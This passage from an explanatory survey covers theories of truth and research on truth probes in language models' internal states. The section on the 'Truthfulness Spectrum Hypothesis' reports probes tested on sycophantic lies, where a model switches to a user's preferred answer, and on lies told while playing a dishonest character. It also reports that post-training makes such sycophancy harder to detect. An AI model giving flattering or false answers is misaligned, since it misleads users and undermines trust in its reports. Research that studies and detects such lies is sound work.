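3. Stop when a round changes nothing.

For example, Ben says "Oslo is in Norway", Carla says "What Ben said is true", and Dan says "What Carla said is false". The first round makes Ben's statement true, the second makes Carla's true, and the third makes Dan's false.

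The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", stays unknown forever because calling it either true or false leads to a contradiction. "This sentence is true" also stays unknown forever, but because it could consistently be either. So a statement can remain unknown without being contradictory.

A statement can even remain unknown when only one value is possible. Consider three speakers:

- A says that B's statement is true.
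- B says that C's statement is false.
- C says that A's statement is false and B's statement is true.

Kripke's method makes no progress here. A's value depends on B's, B's on C's, and C's on the other two, so the first round changes nothing. But anyone can solve the puzzle by trying out the possibilities. If C's statement were true, B's would also be true, since that is part of what C says. But B says that C's statement is false, so C's statement can't be true. It must be false, which makes B's true, which makes A's true. These values are consistent, because C wrongly says that A's statement is false.

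Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed an alternative, the revision theory of truth. It starts from a guess about every statement instead of from "unknown". Each round re-evaluates all the statements on the assumption that the previous values were right. A statement counts as settled, on a strict version of the test, if it ends up with the same stable value whatever the first guess was. If the first guess is that all three speakers said something true, the values go round in a circle:

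| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | true | true | true |
| Round 1 | true | false | false |
| Round 2 | false | true | false |
| Round 3 | true | true | true |

Seven of the eight possible first guesses end up in this circle. Only the correct guess stays as it is, so revision does not settle the puzzle either.

The two methods sometimes give different results. "Either this statement is true or it is not true" stays unknown on Kripke's method, because both halves are unknown. On the revision theory, it becomes true in the first round, whichever value you guess.

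### Paradoxes that aren't there

The puzzle about A, B and C comes from *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026), which tests whether language models mistake such systems for contradictions. Bae gave four open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 11B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-VL 8B) 56 circular systems of four to six statements. The models had to say whether a particular statement was true, false or undetermined, or whether the whole system was inconsistent. Each system had exactly one solution, so "inconsistent" was always wrong.

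For comparison, Bae made a version of each system without cycles by replacing some references with their correct values. In the example, C's statement could become "false and true". Kripke's method would then make C's statement false in the first round, B's true in the second and A's true in the third. The solution is the same, but a reader can now reach it by following the references.

The models called the circular systems inconsistent 31.0 percentage points more often than the versions without cycles. The difference was 57 points for Gemma, 44 for the larger Llama, and about 12 for Qwen and the smaller Llama, though the smaller Llama's result could be due to chance. The models' accuracy was 32 per cent on the circular systems and 72 per cent on those without cycles.

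Bae also compared the circular systems with versions without cycles that were about equally predictable to the models as text. The difference was 37.1 points, so unusual wording doesn't explain the result.

Circular reference alone was not enough to produce the error. In a smaller set of English sentences that all referred to themselves, the models called a sentence "inconsistent" 23.4 points more often when Kripke's method could not settle it. But most of this difference came from sentences whose only possible value was false. For example, "This statement is both true and not true" is false, but it also contains a contradiction, so the models' mistake is understandable.

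The models also did not follow the revision theory. Fifteen of the 56 circular systems reach the same solution from every first guess, although Kripke's method settles nothing in them. The models called these 15 inconsistent only slightly less often than the other 41. Bae concludes that models treat a failure to settle truth values step by step as a sign of contradiction. This rule of thumb works for the liar sentence, but it also leads them to report paradoxes where there are none. Overall, the models called 43 per cent of the circular systems with one or more solutions inconsistent, and only 64 per cent of those with none.

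Two further comparisons test whether the problem has to do with truth. In one, Bae rewrote each circular system as logical formulas that mention neither truth nor speakers. "A says that B's statement is true" became the equivalent of "(A or not B) and (B or not A)". The models gave the verdict "inconsistent" 36.4 percentage points less often, but they found the formulas even harder. Their accuracy fell to 18 per cent, and their most common mistake was to answer that the value was undetermined. The formulas remove the chain of references as well as the word "true", so this comparison can't show which of the two affected the verdicts.

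The other comparison is more informative because it kept the chain of references. Bae replaced true and false statements with on/off registers whose states depended on one another. The difference between circular systems and those without cycles was 32.1 points with registers and 29.9 points with puzzles about truth. If the models had failed because they lacked the concept of truth, they should have done better with the registers, so they seem to have trouble with circular dependence of any kind.

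The models' answers were also unstable. Bae normally ran the puzzles in batches, which should give the same answers as running them one at a time. But when he reran 256 of them individually, only 175 answers stayed the same. This looks more like unreliable reasoning than a consistent misunderstanding of a word. However, the difference between the two kinds of system hardly changed.

The versions without cycles are a modest test of blind endorsement, because a model has to look up B's statement to see what follows from "B is true". The four models did this fairly often, but 72 per cent is far from mastery. None of them is among the best models of 2026, and Bae notes that models trained to reason about such puzzles may behave differently.

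Bae reports no results for people, so it is unclear whether they would do better. A person who follows the references between A, B and C will also go in circles, and must think to try each possibility instead. Many people would probably give up and call the puzzle a paradox, but nobody would conclude from this that they did not know what "true" means.

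## Whether models' internal states separate true statements from false ones

The evidence so far has come from models' answers, which can mislead. When a model wrongly answered that a user did not believe the myth about brains, it had probably detected that the myth was false and then answered the wrong question. Researchers can look for such information directly in a model's internal states, which often differ enough for a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones. But the difference can disappear or reverse with a different kind of statement, so researchers disagree about what it represents.

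### How to build a truth probe

A truth probe takes an internal state as its input and outputs a verdict on the statement that the model has just processed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built some of theirs as follows:

1. They took 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and set 478 aside for testing.
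2. They ran each statement through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers. At each layer, they recorded the 4,096 numbers that the model computed at the final full stop, where it can draw on every earlier word.
3. They used the other 1,116 statements to train one probe for each layer.

Each probe uses this formula:

P(true) = σ(w · (h − m)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the internal state, m is the average state over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For a state with only two numbers, if h − m is (2, −1) and w is (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, which σ turns into a probability of about 0.92. Training adjusts w until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0. The truth direction is the direction of w, since moving an internal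 state that way raises the probability the probe assigns.

Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that rates every false statement above every true one scores 0.

A probe could, in principle, create the distinction it appears to detect. To check this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Four kinds of probe trained on statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights, and all four scored 1 with the original weights. The probes must therefore have relied on something the model learned in training, though this might not have been truth.

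### A search without labels

People have to label the training statements as true or false, so the labels can't cover questions people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave a model two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". People can know that exactly one of the texts gives the right answer without knowing which one.

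A probe assigns the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻. Training then makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term encodes the rule for negation. In Tarski's definition, "not F" is true exactly when F is not true, so if probabilities replace truth values, the probabilities of F and "not F" have to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this rule by always assigning 0.5 to both, and the second term penalizes that. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

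The two texts also differ in whether they contain "Yes" or "No". To keep the probe from relying on that word, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state.

The method's average accuracy over five models and ten sets of questions was 71.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option equally often, and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. When absurd questions and answers came before the real question, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy did not fall.

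The loss stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ swap places, so the method sorts answers into two groups without identifying which is true. Dummett made a similar complaint about definitions that would work just as well with the labels "true" and "false" swapped. To score their method, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They also suggested identifying the false group by taking a statement from each group and joining the two with "and". The joint statement is false, so whichever group it falls into must be the false one. But this works only if the model handles "and" as people do. If it treated "and" as "or", the joint statement would fall into the true group, and the researchers would label that group false.

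Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss of Burns and colleagues, who had expected few properties other than truth to do so. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. The first term of the loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1, and the second is zero because one of them is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it detects only whether the number of letters is even.

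The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The method's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many of the 50 runs the probe perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion.

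These experiments show that obeying the rule for negation isn't enough to identify truth. The model's internal states still differed between positive and negative reviews, so the experiments don't show that it lacked the relevant information. Its states differed more between "Banana" and "Shed", and the method picked up the most prominent difference.

### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when it would make sense to treat an internal signal as a belief. They propose four requirements, which a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

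- **Accuracy:** the signal is mostly right on subjects that the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and the rules of probability, and it stays the same when someone rewords a statement without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as people rely on beliefs, to determine its output.

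Researchers who train a probe on labelled statements select for accuracy, while Burns and colleagues selected for a form of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein think neither is enough by itself. A usable set of statements has to be clear and uncontroversial, so the true ones also tend to be easy to verify and widely believed. A probe could be responding to either of those properties instead of truth.

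The requirement of use relates to Frege's distinction between grasping a thought and judging it true. If a model's internal states differed between true and false sentences but nothing the model did depended on the difference, that difference would be hard to call a judgement. The four requirements leave out reference, communicative intentions and accountability. A philosopher who thinks belief or assertion needs any of these could accept that a signal meets all four and still deny that the model has called anything true.

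### Truth and likely text

An accurate probe might be detecting only how likely a text is, as people who think models track only plausibility would expect. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this in *The Geometry of Truth*, using the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

They used sentences in which the likely wording can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model rates "France" as the most probable country, although "France" makes the sentence false. The table shows the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability this model gave it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose together, and −1 that one always fell as the other rose.

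| Statements | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| What a Spanish word means | 0.95 | −0.89 |

Marks and Tegmark then trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These plausibility probes did well on the plain Spanish translations but worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where likely text tends to be false.

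Probes trained on true and false statements generalized better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified over 95 per cent of the plain translations. Plausibility could explain some of that success, since the true translations are also the likely ones. The negated translations are a better test because the likely sentence is usually false. Adding negated sentences about cities to the training set improved the probes' performance on negated translations too. This is good evidence that the models represent something about the truth of simple statements beyond how likely the words are.

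### Testing the signal with "not" and "and"

Tarski's clauses suggest a coherence test. The signal for "Paris is not in France" should be the opposite of the signal for "Paris is in France", and the signal for two statements joined by "and" should depend on both.

Early probes failed on sentences containing "not". In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy for their probes, but their statements contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein recount testing these probes in an earlier paper. Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once they added negated sentences, even when they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences.

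In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models' internal states separate true statements from false ones along two directions. A general truth direction works for all statements, while a polarity direction works for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. Because both directions work for affirmative statements, a probe trained only on those uses a mixture of the two.

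A simplified calculation shows what happens next. Let g be the general part of the difference between true and false statements and n the polarity part, and suppose that they are at right angles. The average true state minus the average false state is then:

- g + n for affirmative statements
- g − n for negated statements

A probe trained on affirmative statements measures states along g + n. How well it separates negated statements depends on

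(g + n) · (g − n) = |g|² − |n|².

The probe classifies negated statements correctly only if the general part is larger than the polarity part. If the polarity part is larger, the result is negative and the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If the two parts are equal, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones.

Poulis and colleagues found this pattern when they examined Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. The probe still separated true statements from false ones, but it ranked nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, they explained about 33 per cent each. In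 the middle layers, the general direction became dominant, and the probe worked on negated statements too.

Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions reflect a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal feature of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark earlier found a similar progression in the middle-sized LLaMA-2 model. Affirmative and negated statements about cities separated in opposite directions in its early layers. The directions were at right angles further on and lined up in later layers. Perhaps the early layers encode the association between Paris and France, and later ones incorporate the effect of "not".

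Bao and colleagues argue that when probes fail on statements with "not", the cause is more the model than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five for Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six for its post-trained version.

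This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so even results barely better than chance qualified. They also tested the two Llama 3.1 8B models at layers 12 and 13, close to where the two directions are equally strong. A later layer might have given better results for those models. The early failures are therefore evidence about particular models and layers, and they don't show that every language model lacks a signal that reverses under "not".

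The results for "and" look better. Bao and colleagues found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements did better than chance on pairs joined by "and" or by "or", though they did less well with "or" on three topics. Poulis and colleagues also found that a probe trained on single facts worked well on pairs joined by "and".

However, AUROC is a poor test of whether the signal combines correctly. Suppose the signal were 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and the signal for two statements joined by "and" or "or" were just their average. Two truths would get 1, a truth and a falsehood 0.5, and two falsehoods 0. An "and" sentence is true only if it scores 1, and an "or" sentence is false only if it scores 0, so in both tests every true sentence would rank above every false one. The signal would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on both tests while ignoring the difference between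 "and" and "or". Researchers could rule this out by joining the same truth and falsehood with each word and checking that the probe classifies the "and" sentence as false and the "or" sentence as true.

### Statements that take several steps to check

Uniformity is harder to meet than accuracy. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly two of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. With two cities, a model doesn't need to count, because it can check each city separately, as it would for an "and" sentence.

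Arithmetic gave similar results. True and false sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", became easy to separate in later layers than simple facts did. The internal states for true and false sums overlapped more as the number of operations rose to two and then three. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

These probes read the model's state at the end of the statement, before the model could write out any working. It may not have finished the sum by then, and a probe can't detect a true-or-false result that the model hasn't computed. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, and the harder statements were also longer, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the counting itself.

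The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one for the same facts without the question. But the question also helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on two-operation sums reached an AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts with the question, but worked poorly without it. A model may compute whether a statement is correct more reliably when asked.

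### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. They prepared about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds below and 4,000 for the last:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
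- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- **Ethical:** "I told the jury the correct information."

In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the other four.

The result is impressive, but it makes the signal harder to interpret. If a signal treats the sentence about Frodo like the one about boiling water, it can't simply represent whether a sentence fits the actual world, as a correspondence theory would require. People also call the sentence about Frodo true, meaning true in the story. The ethical statements raise a bigger problem. Nobody can tell whether "I told the jury the correct information" is true without knowing who said it. The researchers labelled it true because most people would approve of the behaviour. The five kinds may therefore share something broader than truth, such as being correct or acceptable.

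The same probes did little better than chance on two sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For "sycophantic" lies, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user then expected falsehoods, they counted true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

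In both sets, the labels mark lying rather than falsehood. On the expectation-inverted set, a probe that tracked truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0, because every "lie" was true, while one that tracked the user's expectations perfectly would score 1. The score of 0.55 fits neither, which suggests that playing a dishonest character disturbed the signal.

The sycophantic set has a different weakness. Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its true belief. But a mathematician's opinion is some evidence about a mathematical question, so a model that switches answers may have been persuaded, in which case there was no lie for the probe to detect.

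Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, and it worked well on each. They conclude that truth directions lie on a spectrum, from those that work for every set to those that work for only one. They think a probe that fails on a new set may have missed the general direction. They also allow that the general direction could be a combination of several specific ones. If so, the researchers may have assembled it by supplying labels from every set, and the model would not have the single, uniform signal that Herrmann and Levinstein were looking for.

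Post-training seems to make sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on the first four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models. After post-training, it fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model.

### Statements about things that don't exist

These probes sort statements into true and false, which is a problem when a model has no information either way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for a third class, "neither". They wrote statements about invented cities, medicines and other things that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

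The researchers tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion weights. Ordinary probes often confidently classified these invented statements as true or false, even though they had been adapted so that they could abstain. Probes trained on all three classes did much better. The best method also used every word of a statement instead of only the last position, and it transferred better to new subjects.

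"Unknown" would be a better label for this third class than "neither", because a model lacks information about an invented name like "Staakess". The class differs from the truth-value gap in "The patients improved", where someone can know all the facts and still hesitate to call the sentence true or false. It is closer to the statements that models could neither verify nor refute in Allen and colleagues' system. A probe might also recognize invented names because they look unusual. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest checking the result with more natural examples, such as facts from after a model's training.

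They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and they conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites. But the third class, invented statements, could produce this result by itself. For example, if true statements are at the right end of a horizontal line, false ones at the left end, and invented ones above the middle, the direction that best separates true statements from everything else points right and slightly down, away from both other groups. The direction for false statements points left and slightly down. These directions are not opposites, even though true and false statements differ only along the horizontal line.

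### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can show that a model's internal states contain information, but researchers have to change those states to find out whether the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark gave the LLaMA-2 models statements about Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and compared the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word. They then shifted the internal states along a truth direction and measured how much the answer changed. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means it made the model call false statements true as confidently as it normally did true ones, or call true statements false as confidently as it normally did false ones.

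They compared two ways of finding a direction. One was the method of training weights described earlier. The other simply subtracts the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones. For the 13B model, the effects were:

| Training text | Method | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements, with and without "not" | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
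| City statements, with and without "not" | Trained weights | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Trained weights | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A direction found from statements about cities could almost completely reverse the model's true-or-false answers about Spanish words, so the model seems to use something along that direction. The two methods gave about equally accurate probes, but their directions had very different effects on the model's answers. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the probe's direction.

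The third row weakens the case that the model uses truth, because a direction based only on the likelihood of text also had a large effect. True translations are nearly always likely text, so this experiment can't fully separate truth from likelihood. Repeating it with negated translations would be a better test.

Other experiments found smaller effects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted internal states just before the end of a statement, for instance after "The city of Riga is in". Shifting states along their "true" direction affected the correct ending differently from random words of the same length, so it did more than disrupt the model in general. Of the four directions they tried, the difference of averages had the weakest effect, although it was usually the strongest in Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

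Ying and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability it assigned to the right answer to the probability it assigned to a wrong one. Shifting the model along directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average. Shifting it along the general direction lowered the ratio by about 7 per cent, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more. The general direction therefore best meets the requirement of uniformity but did worse on the requirement of use than most of the specific ones, though the effects are small.

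Herrmann and Levinstein would want a change to a model's internal state to affect more than its verdicts of "true" and "false". Suppose researchers shifted that state so that the model treated "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model used the signal as a belief, it should stop recommending an umbrella to someone about to walk into the rain. The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome did change its travel advice, but it altered a particular fact and not a general truth signal. Herrmann and Levinstein noted in 2024 that nobody had comprehensive tests of whether models use such a signal across different tasks, partly because researchers lack an overall understanding of how models produce their output.

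All the models in these experiments are old by late-2026 standards. Burns and colleagues used models from 2019 to 2021, Chinchilla dates from 2022, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. The later studies used Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024. Unlike newer models, none of these were trained to write out long reasoning before answering. The trend that Bao and colleagues found suggests that the signal may be more consistent in today's stronger models. But those models have also had more post-training, and in the Llama models post-training seemed to weaken the link between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods.

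## Whether the internal signal follows truth or what people say

A probe that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain" could be detecting what is true or only what people say, because nearly everyone who writes about Paris says it is in France. The two are hard to tell apart because, as Herrmann and Levinstein noted, the true statements researchers can test with are usually also widely believed. Some researchers have therefore asked how training could produce a truth signal at all. Others have trained models on falsehoods to see whether the signal follows the falsehoods.

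### How prediction could produce a truth signal

Training on prediction doesn't reward truth as such, but tracking whether a text is reliable helps a model predict what comes next. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

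They designed an artificial world to work out what a model could gain from this pattern. Each text makes two statements, for example that the capital of France is Paris and that Churchill was British. In a share ρ of the texts, both answers are right. In the rest, a program picks both answers at random from a list of N possible ones. Suppose a model has memorized all the right answers and must predict the second answer in a text.

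The cost of a prediction, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the answer that actually came next. For example, a probability of ½ costs 1 bit, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. If N is large, the average costs are:

- **If the model can tell whether the text is true:** the cost is 0 for a true text and log₂ N for a false one, where all N answers are equally likely. The average is (1 − ρ) log₂ N.
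- **If it ignores this:** it gives the right answer a probability of about ρ and every other answer about (1 − ρ)/N. The average is −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ N.

Subtracting the first average from the second leaves the gain:

gain = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ).

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain someone should be about a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. If half the texts are true, the gain is 1 bit. If 99 per cent are true, the gain is about 0.08 bits, with 0.014 from the true texts and 0.066 from the false ones. The rare false texts contribute most of the gain because the model avoids being confidently wrong about them.

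Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a single-layer network and examined how it detected false texts. The first subject, "the capital of France", pushes the network's internal state towards the answer it has memorized, "Paris". The answer given in the text pushes the state away from whatever that answer is. The two pushes largely cancel if the text says "Paris", leaving a state made up of small numbers, but they don't cancel if it says "Rome", so larger numbers remain.

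The network then rescales every state to the same overall size, as language models generally do. After a true statement, rescaling enlarges what is left, including the prediction for the second answer, so the network becomes more confident. It becomes less confident after a false statement. Rescaling also puts true and false statements on opposite sides of a boundary that a linear probe can find. So the truth signal is a by-product of comparing a statement with memory.

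The network learned in two phases when training could adjust every part of it. With 512 subjects and 99 per cent of the texts true, it memorized the answers within the first 1,000 batches of training examples, but still predicted the right second answer after a false first one. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at about the time the network became less confident after false statements. The signal took longer to appear when a higher share of the texts was true. It never appeared when all the texts were true, which fits the formula because the gain is then zero.

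Small networks trained on ordinary factual sentences also went through these two phases when the researchers paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, whose developers had not paired its training text this way. When a sentence about the language someone speaks followed two false sentences, the right answer was about 4.5 times less probable than when it followed two true ones. Shifting the model's internal states along its truth direction tended to make the right answer more probable again.

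This can explain real models only if real text also has the pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for it in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event, marking about 2.1 per cent of mentions as certainly false. If these were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair would be false about 0.044 per cent of the time. In pairs from the same article, both were false 0.09 per cent of the time, about twice as often.

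This check is weaker than it looks, because such labels record whether the article says an event happened. If an article correctly reports that a storm killed nobody, the deaths are labeled "false" even though the article's claim is true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster together, but not that errors do.

In this research's artificial world, the "true" answer for a given subject is the one that appears most often in training. If the program had usually given "Madrid" as the capital of France, the network would have developed the same signal, and "Paris" would have counted as false. The mechanism explains how a model could come to represent agreement with most of what it has read, which matches truth only where most of the text is right.

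### Learning who is reliable

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, had earlier proposed that models learn about kinds of author. Health agencies and serious newspapers write in a similar style and tend to be right about many subjects, so a model could group them into a truthful "persona" and conspiracy websites into an untruthful one. It could then predict that a new text in the style of a health agency will be accurate, even on a subject health agencies rarely discuss.

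To test this, the researchers trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, then tested it on unrelated questions of the same kind. An automated judge rated 39 per cent of its answers truthful before the training and 74 per cent after. Training on false answers instead lowered the share to 10 per cent, and training on ordinary quiz questions didn't help. Knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help a model answer questions about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general.

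That change may have been fairly superficial, though. As Joshi and colleagues note, "no" is often the right answer in this collection, so the model might have learned to say "no" more often. On a second collection of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, but training on false answers had a clear effect, lowering the share to 31 per cent.

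The researchers also used a more controlled, artificial version with invented authors and arithmetic symbols. Each symbol had two meanings. For example, an author who used a symbol for addition would write that 3 and 2 give 5, while one who used it for subtraction would write that they give 1. The researchers chose at random which meaning to call true. They trained networks on the authors' equations but held back some authors' equations for one symbol.

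When some of the other authors were reliable about every symbol and the rest were unreliable, the network predicted that an author who had been reliable so far would also use the new symbol correctly. But when each of the other authors was right about a different half of the symbols, it predicted that the most reliable author would get the new symbol wrong, because the most similar author had got it wrong. The network had learned which authors agree with one another. Nothing in the equations marked one group as right, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would have made no difference to what it learned.

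Probes could recover both the true and the false answer to an equation from the network's internal states, no matter which author was supposedly writing. The network seemed to compute both answers and then select the one that suited the author. Joshi and colleagues don't claim that models have a robust concept of truth, because the features that group reliable authors together might have little to do with truth.

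The two explanations make different predictions about popular myths. Suppose that most texts repeat the myth that we use only 10 per cent of our brains, but encyclopedias describe it as false. A signal that followed the most common answer would mark the myth as true, while one that followed reliable authors would mark it as false. Neither signal would detect a mistake that also appears in the encyclopedias. To detect it, a signal would have to depend on whether a claim fits with other things the model has learned.

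### Errors that agree with one another

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* examines whether training favours statements that fit together. Each problem in the study's main corpus appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. Small models preferred the correct solutions only when the errors were inconsistent.

The usual test for such a preference compares the correct answer with one false answer, which can make a model seem to prefer correct answers when it does not. Suppose that half the answers in the training text are correct and the other half are divided equally among ten different errors. A model that only reproduces these frequencies will give the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and each error 5 per cent. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single error, although the model has no preference between right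 and wrong. The study therefore adds up the probabilities of all the possible errors. On its main corpus, models with fewer than 86 million weights showed no preference for correct answers by this measure, although they had seemed to have one by the usual measure.

Models also failed to favour truth over a consistent falsehood in ordinary prose. One experiment trained them on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them unchanged and half with every "France" replaced by "Japan", every "Paris" by "Tokyo", and so on. When tested on new paragraphs, the models assigned the original a higher probability than the altered version only 46 to 49 per cent of the time. Frequency in the training data mattered more than truth. When 60 per cent of the solutions in a mathematics dataset followed a consistent false rule, the model assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72 per cent of pairs.

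Larger models, with up to 3 billion weights, also met a third kind of error. The false answer varied from problem to problem, but the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten adjustments produced it. The table gives the results for a model with 474 million weights, where 50 per cent would mean no preference:

| How the corpus chose its false answers | Probability share of the correct answer |
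|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one consistent rule | 49.9% |
| By a digit that the model could see | 43.4% |

Even in the last case, the correct answer was more probable than the false answer the rule produced. The share might also be lower because these models were worse at arithmetic, which the study can't rule out.

The paper's title refers to an explanation that its current version withdraws. One rule covers all the correct solutions, but each random error has to be stored separately, so a system that compresses its training text might drop the errors. If so, a false rule should do worse the more numbers it takes to store. When this was measured properly, longer rules did no worse than short ones. Whether the model could predict the error seemed to matter more. In one unexplained exception, the correct answer did have an advantage over a simple false rule that affected only the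 first multiplication in a problem.

Bertrand Russell raised a similar problem for the coherence theory of truth. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he suggested that an imaginative enough novelist could invent a history of the world that fitted everything we know but differed from what happened. If truth were only coherence, this history would be as true as the real one. A model trained equally on correct solutions and on solutions that follow one false rule is like a reader who has both histories and no other evidence.

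The experiments show that coherence may fail to lead a text predictor to the truth when an error is as consistent and common as the correct answer. Unlike Russell's objection, they concern what a system can learn rather than what truth consists in, so they don't refute the coherence theory.

Most training text, however, is much richer than these corpora. In richer text, a false rule for multiplication would eventually conflict with something else, such as a count of the tiles on a floor, but these corpora include no evidence of that kind. In one variant that added chains of checks to the solutions, the models favoured the correct ones more often, though the study tested this only by comparing pairs of answers.

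### Truths that may not hang together

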